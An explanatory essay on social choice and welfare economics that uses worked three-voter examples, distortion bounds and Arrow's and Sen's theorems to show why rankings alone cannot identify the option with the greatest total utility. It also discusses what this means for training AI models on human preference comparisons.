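# Why rankings alone cannot identify the outcome with the greatest total utility

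## Rankings, utilities and social welfare

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' views into a single decision. Usually, each person ranks the options from best to worst, and a rule picks a winner from those rankings. Utilitarianism, a tradition in moral philosophy and economics, judges a decision by the total utility, or benefit, that it brings to everyone concerned. A ranking shows that a person prefers one option to another, but not how strongly. The option with the greatest total utility may therefore differ between two groups with identical rankings, yet a rule that uses only rankings gives the same answer for both.

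Voting theory and welfare economics have long dealt with the problem that rankings alone cannot identify the outcome with the greatest total utility. The problem now also matters for AI, because developers train AI systems on people's comparisons of answers. Researchers now measure how much total utility a ranking-based rule can lose, and they call the worst-case ratio the rule's distortion.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

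An ordinal preference is a person's ranking of the options, with no information about how far apart they are. The theory normally requires a preference to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Philosophers contest both requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a person who may reasonably have no answer when asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This dispute does not affect the argument about total utility, which needs only voters who have ranked every option.

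A utility function u assigns a number to each option. It represents a person's preference if u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y, and the two are equal when the person is indifferent. If the number of options is finite, every complete and transitive preference has a utility function that represents it. Any other numbers in the same order also represent that preference, so it has infinitely many utility functions.

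A monotone transformation changes a person's utility numbers but keeps their order. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Each column of numbers below represents that ranking, and a monotone transformation can turn any column into any other.

| Option | First set | Squares of the first set | Another set in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
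| Cardiff | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| Bangkok | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Amsterdam | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bangkok lies midway between the other two cities in the first set of numbers but barely above Amsterdam in the last. If we know only the traveller's ranking, we have no reason to prefer either set, and the size of the gaps depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

Averages of ordinal utilities also depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one pair of options has the ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and a second pair has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of all four options unchanged, but the second pair's average rises to 5 and is now the higher one.

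Cardinal utility assigns each option a number, and the differences between these numbers reflect strength of preference. *Utility Theory and Decision Theory* (Fishburn 2018) traces the terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" utility to the economists Hicks and Allen in 1934. Finding cardinal utilities normally requires asking the traveller about more than the three cities themselves. The standard method, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, uses lotteries. The traveller compares a guaranteed trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the questioner adjusts the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the guaranteed trip and the lottery.

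Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. The formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first scale to the second. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies a person's utilities by a positive number and adds a constant. It preserves the ratios of differences between utilities, as the bottom row of the next table shows.

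| Option | u | u′ = 4u + 1 | u squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 3/4 | 4 | 9/16 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How far Bangkok lies along the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 |

Every positive affine transformation is monotone, but many monotone transformations, such as squaring, are not affine. The last column lists the cities in the right order, but if read as cardinal utility, it describes a different traveller, one who would already be indifferent at a 9/16 chance of Cardiff.

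### Adding up over people

A utility profile is a list giving every person's utility for every option. If uᵢ(x) stands for the utility of person i for option x, and there are n people, the utilitarian welfare of x is the sum

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x),

and the utilitarian optimum is the option where this sum is greatest. With a fixed number of people the average picks out the same option as the sum, and many authors use the average. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, trace the aim of maximising the sum to Jeremy Bentham at the end of the eighteenth century. They treat a person's ranking as a proxy for a utility function that the person has, perhaps only implicitly, and does not report.

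Total utility does not depend on how utility is distributed among people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer that is worth 2 to everybody with an answer that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, though someone who cares about equality has reason to prefer the first. Whether this is a good objection to utilitarianism is a separate question from whether rankings can identify the outcome with the greatest total utility.

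Adding utilities also assumes that one unit counts the same for every person. The lottery method does not supply a common unit, because the questioner sets the zero and the unit separately for each person. The economists known as ordinalists denied that comparisons of utility between people had any meaning.

Every utility profile determines one ranking per person, obtained by sorting the options by that person's utility. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes, a person's ranking does not determine their utilities, which it calls a "welfare function".

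### Ballots, labels and other feedback

A voting rule is a function from people's ballots to a winning option or a lottery over options, so identical ballots always give the same winner or lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* covers ballots on which voters mark a single candidate, rank all of them, select several or give each a grade.

Here, "feedback" means any input that depends only on people's rankings. A ranked ballot is feedback, and so is a vote for a single favourite, since a sincere voter's ranking determines that vote. A score from 0 to 10 is not feedback, because two voters with the same ranking can give different scores.

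Feedback can also be a label recording which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on human judgements, mainly uses such labels. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared segments of a learning program's behaviour, and these comparisons replaced the numerical reward that the program's environment would ordinarily supply. With language models, annotators usually pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Sometimes they rank a longer list instead, and developers then often break the ranking into pairs, as Halpern and colleagues describe. The ranking "A above C above B" yields three labels: A over C, A over B, and C over B.

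Real annotators sometimes make mistakes. They may make more of them when two answers are close in quality, and the frequency of their choices would then carry some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. For simplicity, the basic argument assumes that every label follows the annotator's ranking without error.

Organisers of votes and builders of datasets ask for rankings mainly because people find them easier to give than numbers. Boutilier and colleagues cite behavioural economists who argue that people have trouble constructing utilities for options, and add that ordinary choices often reveal an order without anyone asking. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) also attributes the prevalence of rankings mostly to cognitive reasons. In machine learning, another worry is that annotators use numbers noisily and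 calibrate them differently.

Rankings are only somewhat easier to give than numerical utilities. Ranking a long list of candidates is also hard, since a voter may be unable to tell the middling ones apart, and some numerical judgements take little extra time. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), five labellers stated what they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and they reported that each item took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. That figure is anecdotal, but it suggests that habit may partly explain the reliance on rankings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as metadata.

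### Three voters and three options

A very small election is enough to carry the whole argument. Three voters have to choose one of the options A, B and C, and they submit these ballots:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 1 | B | C | A |

Plurality, the most widely used voting rule, counts first places only. A has two, B has one and C has none, so A wins.

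The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, makes use of the whole ballot. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 point and a third place nothing. The totals are

- A: 2 + 2 + 0 = 4
- B: 0 + 0 + 2 = 2
- C: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

and A wins again. Some authors award 3, 2 and 1 points instead, which adds three to every total here and leaves the order alone.

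Pairwise majority, the Marquis de Condorcet's method, compares the options two at a time. Two of the three voters rank A above B, and the same two rank A above C. A therefore beats every other option, which makes it the Condorcet winner. C beats B, also by two votes to one.

| Option | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 |

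An option's Borda points also equal the number of times voters place it above a rival. C, for instance, is above B on two ballots and above A on one, which gives it 3 points. Splitting the three ballots into pairs gives nine labels, and someone who had only those labels, without knowing which voter gave each one, could still work out both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner.

Voting rules do not always agree like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting methods opens with an example of 21 voters and four candidates in which each of the three rules produces a different winner. The plurality winner has 8 first places, although the other 13 voters rank that candidate last. The Borda winner has 44 points, against 38 for the runner-up. The runner-up beats every other candidate head to head, including the Borda winner by 11 votes to 10. Pairwise majority may also produce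 no winner. If a third of the voters rank x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the rest z above x above y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one.

With the three voters, all three rules select A, which has an outright majority of first places, so the result cannot be attributed to an unusual choice of rule. All three voters put C second, but each may consider it almost as good as their favourite or hardly better than their last choice. The rankings therefore do not determine whether A also has the greatest total utility.

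## The invariance argument, step by step

An algorithm's output is invariant under a change of utilities if it stays the same whenever the utilities behind the input change in that way. The output of any rule that works from rankings is invariant under monotone transformations, but the utilitarian optimum is not. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The algorithm's input depends on people's utilities only through their rankings.
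2. Monotone transformations leave everyone's ranking unchanged, even if each person's utilities go through a different one.
3. Such transformations can change which option has the greatest total utility.
4. Therefore, no algorithm that satisfies premise 1 selects the utilitarian optimum for every utility profile.

An "algorithm" here is any procedure that turns an input into a choice, including voting rules and learning programs. Premise 1 states which algorithms the argument is about, and premise 2 follows from the definition of a monotone transformation. Premise 3 can be proved with a single example. If two utility profiles have the same rankings but different optima, the algorithm gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one.

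The conclusion is that every ranking-based algorithm fails on some profile, which is compatible with its being right on many others.

### Three utility profiles behind the same ballots

Two of the three voters in the small election ranked A above C above B, and the third ranked B above C above A. Suppose each voter gives their favourite a utility of 1 and their last choice a utility of 0. The only unknown is then each voter's utility for C, which lies between 0 and 1. Every voter values C at 0.1 in the low-C profile below and at 0.9 in the high-C profile. The high-stakes profile is the low-C profile with the third voter's utilities multiplied by 10.

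| Profile | Each of the two A-first voters | The B-first voter | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-C | A 1, C 0.1, B 0 | B 1, C 0.1, A 0 | **2** | 1 | 0.3 |
| High-C | A 1, C 0.9, B 0 | B 1, C 0.9, A 0 | 2 | 1 | **2.7** |
| High-stakes | A 1, C 0.1, B 0 | B 10, C 1, A 0 | 2 | **10** | 1.2 |

All three profiles produce the same ballots, but each has a different optimum, which proves premise 3. Plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority all select A, which is the optimum in the low-C profile but not in the other two. A rule that selected C from these ballots would select the optimum only in the high-C profile.

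Raising C from 0.1 to 0.9 changes how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. All three voters' numbers undergo the same transformation, so the optimum moves from A to C without any change in how the voters' scales relate to each other. Multiplying the third voter's numbers by 10 changes only the size of that voter's gains and losses relative to other people's. C still lies a tenth of the way from that voter's last choice to their first, so the relative strengths of their preferences stay the same. Rankings therefore omit both the relative strengths of each voter's preferences and how the voters' scales compare, and either omission is enough to prevent us from identifying the optimum.

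Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use the same three ballots and work out when C overtakes A. Let α be how far C falls below A for each of the two A-first voters, and β how far C exceeds A for the third. The totals are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 − 2α + β for C, so C beats A exactly when β is greater than 2α. In the low-C profile, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, and in the high-C profile the values are swapped.

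The "voters" in this version are questions put to a language model, and the "candidates" are the model's ways of answering them. C corresponds to a way of answering that is rarely the best for any one question but does reasonably well on all of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model rechecks its reasoning to correct mistakes, may be such a compromise. They took 50 questions, mostly in mathematics and reasoning, and paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. A language model acting as a human annotator preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Comparisons like these reflect the small disadvantage of backtracking where it was unnecessary. To add up the total utility, one would also need to measure how much backtracking helps on harder questions.

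The argument also applies to a single person. Whitfill and Slocum prove a version in which one developer chooses between two language models, with prompts taking the place of voters. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 to the developer. The other has slightly better wording on two prompts, each worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better overall by 100 to 0.4. The comparisons omit how much each prompt matters, so they would be the same if correcting the medical error were worth only 0.1, even though the second model would then be better.

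The same problem arises if the aim is to make the worst-off voter as well off as possible. In the low-C profile, C is the best choice because its lowest utility is 0.1, while the lowest for A and B is 0. If we add 1 to all the third voter's utilities, A's lowest utility becomes 1 and A becomes the best choice, although no ballot has changed. In a similar general result, *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) shows that when objects are assigned to people who have ranked them, no rule that treats equals equally can maximise the utility of the worst-off person for all utilities that fit the rankings.

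### What the rankings do settle

Rankings still rule some things out. Assume that they are strict (nobody is indifferent between two options) and that utilities can take any values that fit the rankings.

If every voter ranks x above y, then x has the greater total, because each voter contributes more to x's total than to y's. If the voters disagree, the rankings don't determine which total is greater. We can multiply the utilities of one voter on either side by a number large enough to outweigh everyone else's preferences, and no ballot will change. Rankings therefore determine only the comparisons on which voters are unanimous, and these form a partial ordering of the options that economists call the Pareto order.

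An option is therefore certain to have the greatest total utility only if everyone ranks it first, so even one dissenter among a million voters removes the certainty.

Many more options could be the optimum. An option x is a possible optimum exactly when no other option is above x on every ballot. One direction is immediate, since an option that is above x on every ballot also has a greater total. For the other direction, we can construct utilities that make x win. Choose a small number ε. Each voter gives x a utility of 1 − ε, gives the options they rank above x something between 1 − ε and 1, and gives the options below x something between 0 and ε. With n voters,

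total for x = n(1 − ε).

Now take any other option y. At least one voter ranks x above y, and that voter gives y at most ε. The remaining n − 1 voters give y at most 1 each, so

total for y ≤ (n − 1) + ε.

x has the greater total whenever n(1 − ε) > (n − 1) + ε, which simplifies to ε < 1/(n + 1). For three voters, any ε below 1/4 works. With ε = 0.1 and C as the chosen option, every voter values C at 0.9, as in the high-C profile.

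The same construction can give B the greatest total utility without using large numbers. The two voters who rank A first give A 1, C 0.95 and B 0.9, so they hardly mind which option wins. The third voter gives B 0.9, C 0.1 and A 0. B's total is then 2.7, against 2 for each of the others. Shrinking the gaps in two voters' utilities has the same effect as enlarging the gaps in the third's.

None of the three options is above another on all three ballots, so all three are possible optima. Suppose we add an option D that every voter places immediately below C:

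| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | D | B |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |

D can never be the optimum, since every voter ranks C above it. The other three outcomes are still possible. Even B, which two of the three voters rank last, could be the optimum, because any voter's favourite could be. Whenever two voters have different favourites, the rankings leave at least two possible optima, so rankings alone cannot identify the optimum in practically any real election.

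*Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) calls an allocation "possibly" efficient if it is efficient for some utilities that fit the rankings, and "necessarily" efficient if it is efficient for all of them. In these terms, the ballots in the running example have three possible optima and no necessary one.

Economists reached a more general version of the result by studying lotteries that distribute indivisible objects, such as school places. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, recount that Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin conjectured it in 2001 and Andrew McLennan proved it a year later. Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, extended it to any finite set of options. Call a lottery undominated if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone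 and better for someone under all utilities that fit the rankings. A lottery is undominated exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of utilities for some utilities that fit the rankings and some positive weight for each person.

If we know only the rankings, the weights make no difference. Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive weight preserves that person's ranking, so we can treat the weighted numbers as the utilities and take an ordinary sum. Carroll's theorem also covers planners who know less than the full rankings, such as only each person's top few choices, and planners who know more. If a planner knows more, the weighted numbers may not fit that knowledge, and then we cannot treat them as the utilities.

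Rough comparisons between people are possible even without full comparability. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes a model by the economist Amartya Sen in which the weights on people's utilities are unknown but lie within limits. This model ranks more pairs of outcomes than the Pareto order does, but still not all of them.

### Can more data or more computing power help?

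Collecting more ballots would not solve the problem. Suppose a million voters, rather than one, cast each ballot. The totals in the low-C profile become 2 million for A, 1 million for B and 300,000 for C, and the totals in the other two profiles also grow a million-fold, so the optimum in each profile stays the same. A larger sample gives a better estimate of how many people hold each ranking, but that number is the same in all three profiles. Whitfill and Slocum's proof likewise holds for a dataset of any size.

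Asking the same voters again doesn't help if their answers depend only on their rankings, because they will repeat themselves. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help either. Suppose an interviewer meets the low-C voters one day and the high-C voters another day. The first question is the same on both days, since the interviewer has learned nothing yet. The answer is also the same, because it depends only on the ranking. The interviewer then has the same information on both days and so asks the same second question. The same reasoning applies to every later question, so the two interviews are identical and lead to the same choice.

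Well-chosen questions can still save time. With ten options, each voter's ranking contains 45 pairwise comparisons, but a good interviewer can reconstruct it from far fewer. Once the interviewer has the whole ranking, asking for more comparisons adds no information. In the running example, nine answers cover every comparison.

The argument holds however much computing power the algorithm has, because premise 1 restricts only its input. Zhao and colleagues allow unlimited computation and unlimited error-free comparisons, which the algorithm can request as it runs. Even then, they show that for any training method that uses only such comparisons, there is some goal for which the resulting model falls far short of the best one available.

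Some learning algorithms use comparisons to fit a numerical score for each option. If the labels simply follow the rankings, the algorithm fits the same scores to all three profiles. The gaps between the scores then come from the algorithm's assumptions, even though the scores can look like cardinal utilities.

Random choice helps a little. A rule may return a lottery over the options, but it must return the same lottery for all three profiles. The probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/3, and the rule picks that option at most a third of the time in the profile where it is the optimum. Choosing among the three options with equal probability finds the optimum exactly 1/3 of the time in every profile. This is better than a fixed choice, which never finds the optimum in two of the profiles, but it is still far from reliable.

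All these replies leave premise 1 in place. The argument no longer applies once people's answers depend on something other than their own ranking, as when annotators make mistakes on close comparisons or voters stay home. Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that people are less likely to vote on decisions that barely affect them. In the high-stakes profile, the two A-first voters might stay home, in which case B would win. Turnout would then be an imperfect signal of strength of preference, since people also stay home for reasons unrelated to how much they care.

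Voters may also think about one another. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, suppose that person i ranks the options by

(1 − γ) × uᵢ(x) + γ × W(x)/n,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the voter puts on the average utility of the whole group. If γ is 1/2 for everyone in the running example, the three profiles no longer produce the same ballots. In the high-C profile all three voters put C first. In the high-stakes profile all three put B first, and in the low-C profile A still has two first places out of three. Plurality now finds the optimum each time.

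With γ at 0.1, however, the low-C and high-C profiles both produce the original ballots again, so the argument still applies. A little public spirit is therefore not enough to identify the optimum, though Flanigan and colleagues show that it can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Voters also need some idea of how the options affect other people, which Flanigan and colleagues suggest public deliberation could provide. They show that their bounds worsen only gradually as voters' estimates become less accurate.

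### Missing the optimum by a little or by a lot

An algorithm that cannot identify the optimum may still come close to it, but how close depends on which utilities are possible. Flanigan and colleagues describe an election in which 50 voters prefer a and 50 prefer b. The supporters of a have utility 1 for a and 0 for b, while the supporters of b have 0 for a and 100 for b. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of a, the total utility is 50 when it could have been 5,000. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the ratio between these totals as large as we like.

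Anshelevich and colleagues use a similar tie, but each voter's utilities now add up to 1. In their example, a's supporters have a utility of about 1/2 for each option, and b's supporters have 1 for b and 0 for a. With n voters, a's total is about n/4 and b's is 3n/4. The rule still cannot identify the better option, but choosing the wrong one here reduces the total by a factor of only about 3. Rankings can even be good enough on average if we know how utilities are distributed. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites a proof that the Borda count gives the highest expected total of any rule that awards points by position, if voters' utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution.

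Manski shows how a planner might choose sensibly without knowing the optimum. In his model, a population votes on whether to replace an existing policy with a new one. Everyone has to vote and does so honestly, and all utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale. The planner also knows how well off people are under the existing policy, which the ballots don't reveal.

Suppose that everyone has utility 0.5 now and that 60 per cent vote for the new policy. Its supporters would have between 0.5 and 1 under it, and its opponents between 0 and 0.5. The average under the new policy therefore lies between

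0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The current average of 0.5 falls inside this range, so the planner does not know which policy is better. Manski proves that the current average always falls inside the range, because the supporters could gain almost nothing while the opponents lose everything they have, or gain as much as possible while the opponents lose almost nothing.

The planner can still compare the possible mistakes. Keeping the existing policy could forgo up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and adopting the new one could lose up to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible loss would adopt the new policy. If everyone had 0.7 now, with the same 60 per cent in favour, keeping the existing policy could forgo up to 0.18 and adopting the new one could lose up to 0.28, so the same planner would keep the existing policy despite the majority against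 it. In general, this method adopts the new policy if its share of the vote is greater than the current average utility. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome of each choice would never adopt it. Both methods are reasonable responses to uncertainty, but the planner still doesn't know which policy has the greater total utility.

### Honest and dishonest voters

The argument so far assumes that every voter is honest. Voters may also misreport their preferences to get a better result, but that is a separate problem. If the three voters truthfully reported their utilities on a common scale, anyone could add them up and find the optimum. But voters would have a reason to falsify their reports. The third voter, for example, could report 10 for B when the true figure was 1.

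Dishonesty can also be a problem when the rankings are all the planner wants to know. *Mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences* (2018) gives an example with one person, four options and a planner whose aims depend only on that person's ranking. If the ranking is a, d, b, c, the planner wants an even lottery between a and d. If it is b, c, a, d, the planner wants an even lottery between b and c. If it is a, b, c, d, either lottery will do. A person with this last ranking might prefer either lottery, depending on how strongly they feel about each option. If the planner has chosen in advance the lottery this person likes less, the person can get the other by submitting a false ranking. The planner can avoid this by asking which lottery the person prefers, so a question about strength of preference helps even though the planner's aims do not depend on the answer.

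*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes rules that see only rankings and choose by lottery among m options, when each voter's utilities add up to 1. Even with honest voters, the best such rule has a worst-case loss that grows in proportion to √m. If the rule must also ensure that nobody can gain by lying, the loss grows in proportion to √(m log m). Preventing gains from lying therefore adds a factor of √(log m), which grows far more slowly than the √m loss that comes from seeing only rankings.

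## What each kind of utility information permits

Rankings leave out the strengths of each person's preferences and a common unit for comparing them between people. Choices among lotteries can supply the strengths but not the unit. Economists have worked out which rules remain possible when a planner has the strengths, the unit, both or neither.

### What lotteries add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the lottery method works for anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive. If the person prefers x to y and y to z, they must find some lottery between x and z as good as y. If they prefer x to y, they must also prefer a lottery with x as a prize to the same lottery with y in its place. Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, which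 is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

As with the traveller's cities, the zero and the unit remain arbitrary, so the utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation.

In the three-voter election, a questioner can ask each voter what probability of getting their favourite, and otherwise their last choice, would be exactly as good as getting C for certain. Every voter answers 0.1 in the low-C profile and 0.9 in the high-C profile, so the answers distinguish these two profiles, which the ballots could not. In the high-stakes profile, the third voter still answers 0.1, because multiplying all of a voter's utilities by 10 does not change the answer. The answers therefore do not distinguish this profile from the low-C profile, although the optimum is A in one and B in the other.

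To see how much depends on the missing unit, multiply the third voter's utilities in the low-C profile by a positive number k. The totals become

- A: 2
- B: k
- C: 0.2 + 0.1k

A is the optimum if k is below 2, and B is if k is above 2, but no question about lotteries can reveal k. Adding a constant to the third voter's utilities raises all three totals equally and does not change the optimum, so a utilitarian needs a common unit for the voters' utilities but not a common zero.

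A rough idea of the unit may be enough to identify the optimum. In the high-C profile, the same calculation gives 2 for A, k for B and 1.8 + 0.9k for C, so C has the greatest total for any k between 2/9 and 18. Sen called this kind of knowledge partial comparability, and proposed ranking one option above another only if its total is higher under every unit the planner considers possible. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, repeats Sen's illustration that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined loss.

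Voters' answers about lotteries may also reflect their attitudes to risk. A cautious voter might insist on a high chance of A before giving up a guaranteed C, even if they think C is much worse than A. Economists and philosophers dispute whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure strength of preference.

### Five classes of information

Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in 1951, studied functions that turn a list of people's rankings into a single social ranking. In 1970 Sen replaced people's rankings with their utilities, and defined a social welfare functional as a function that assigns a social ranking of the options to every utility profile.

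Some features of a utility profile may be arbitrary, such as the zero on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Sen therefore specified which changes to the numbers preserve the information in a profile, and required the social ranking to stay the same under them. The more changes that preserve the information, the less information the numbers carry and the fewer rules meet this requirement. In the table, uᵢ is person i's old utility function, vᵢ is the new one, and the multipliers aᵢ and a are positive.

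| Information class | Permitted change | What remains meaningful | A rule that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | vᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate monotone transformation φᵢ for each person | Each person's ranking | Borda count |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | vᵢ = aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Ratios between one person's utility differences | Product of everyone's gains over a baseline option |
| Ordinal, level-comparable | vᵢ = φ(uᵢ), with the same φ for everyone | Who is better off than whom | Maximin, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person |
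| Cardinal, unit-comparable | vᵢ = auᵢ + bᵢ | Whether one person gains more than another loses | Utilitarian sum |
| Fully comparable | vᵢ = auᵢ + b | Both levels and gains | A weighted average of the mean utility and the lowest utility |

Unit comparability and level comparability are different kinds of information, and neither includes the other. Adding 1 to one voter's utilities can change maximin's choice, as it did in the low-C profile, but does not change the utilitarian optimum. Raising everyone's utilities in the high-C profile to the fourth power turns each 0.9 into about 0.656. C still has the highest minimum, so maximin selects it, but its total falls from 2.7 to about 1.97 and A becomes the utilitarian choice.

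Even full comparability limits how a rule can respond to inequality. Roberts considers a society of two people in which utilities of 10 and 10 are as good as 8 and 14. The weighted average in the table produces this judgement if the mean counts for 2/3 and the minimum for 1/3. Halving everyone's utilities and adding 5 leaves the equal pair at 10 and 10 but changes the unequal pair to 9 and 12. Doubling everyone's utilities and subtracting 10 also leaves the equal pair unchanged but changes the unequal pair to 6 and 18. Any rule whose rankings stay the same under these changes must treat all four pairs as equally good, so it cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

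The framework also takes the utilities as given. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a preparatory stage in which an observer chooses comparable utilities for everyone. They accept that reasonable observers may choose differently.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Arrow's theorem applies to two or more people and three or more options. Stated in Sen's framework, it shows that no social welfare functional meets all five of these conditions:

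- **Unrestricted domain.** It produces a social ranking for every utility profile.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone gets more utility from x than from y, then x ranks above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single person's ranking always becomes the social ranking.
- **Ordinal non-comparability.** The social ranking depends on utilities only through each person's ranking.

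Each condition is essential, because any four of them can be met together. Pairwise majority violates only unrestricted domain, since it produces a cycle on some profiles. A fixed ranking that ignores everybody's wishes violates only weak Pareto, a dictatorship violates only non-dictatorship, and the utilitarian sum violates only ordinal non-comparability.

The Borda count violates only independence. In the three-voter election, it puts A above C by 4 points to 3. If the B-first voter changes their ballot to C above B above A, then A and C tie at 4 points each. B's position has changed the result between A and C, even though every voter still ranks those two in the same order as before.

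The invariance argument about the utilitarian optimum is separate from Arrow's theorem. It does not assume independence, and it concerns only finding the greatest total. Arrow's theorem does not rule out the Borda count, which violates independence, but the Borda count still selects A in the high-C profile, where C has the greatest total.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains if we replace ordinal non-comparability with cardinal non-comparability and keep the other four conditions. Lotteries therefore do not offer a way out of Arrow's theorem, even though they provide more information than rankings.

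Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof that the two information classes impose the same restriction under independence. Independence lets the planner use only two utilities per person when comparing two options, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Suppose a voter values A at 1 and C at 0.1. Squaring these utilities gives 1 and 0.01, and so does the affine formula 1.1u − 0.1. A rule that gives the same ranking after every affine change must therefore give the same ranking after squaring, and the same reasoning covers every other monotone transformation. The planner could use the fact that C lies a tenth of the way from B to A only by looking at all three options together, which independence forbids.

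### Does escaping Arrow's theorem require comparisons between people?

Sen concluded that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" and turned to comparisons of utility between people, which Blackorby and Bossert also consider the most promising way out. Many social choice theorists now reply that a planner could keep non-comparability and give up independence instead. The Borda count does this with ordinal information. Relative utilitarianism does it with cardinal information, by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them.

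Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts both examples but argues that these rules also compare people. Relative utilitarianism compares where an option falls between one person's worst and best options with where it falls between another person's. The Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. Giving up independence makes these comparisons possible, so Baccelli sees less difference between the two escapes than others usually do. Baccelli's revised claim is that a planner must compare people's welfare or some other information about them.

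Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, whom Baccelli quotes, had already suggested that such a weak claim "may not be very profound", since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. But what the rule compares matters a great deal to a utilitarian. The Borda count gives C one point from every voter, halfway between the points for first and last place, whether the voters value C at 0.1 or 0.9. It compares places in a ranking, which may be a poor guide to benefits.

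Baccelli also describes a way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result while keeping both independence and non-comparability. It requires utilities that are always positive and have a meaningful zero, which preferences over lotteries alone do not provide. The only permitted change is to multiply each person's utilities by a positive number, which can differ between people. With such utilities, rules that multiply people's utilities together, possibly after raising each to a power, meet the rest of Arrow's conditions.

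### Why unit comparability leads to the utilitarian sum

If gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not (unit comparability), the utilitarian sum is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved this by adapting a result by John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty. The conditions are an unrestricted domain, independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, and invariance under the changes that unit comparability permits. Strong Pareto means that an option is better if it is worse for nobody and better for somebody. Anonymity means that swapping people's utility functions does not change the social ranking.

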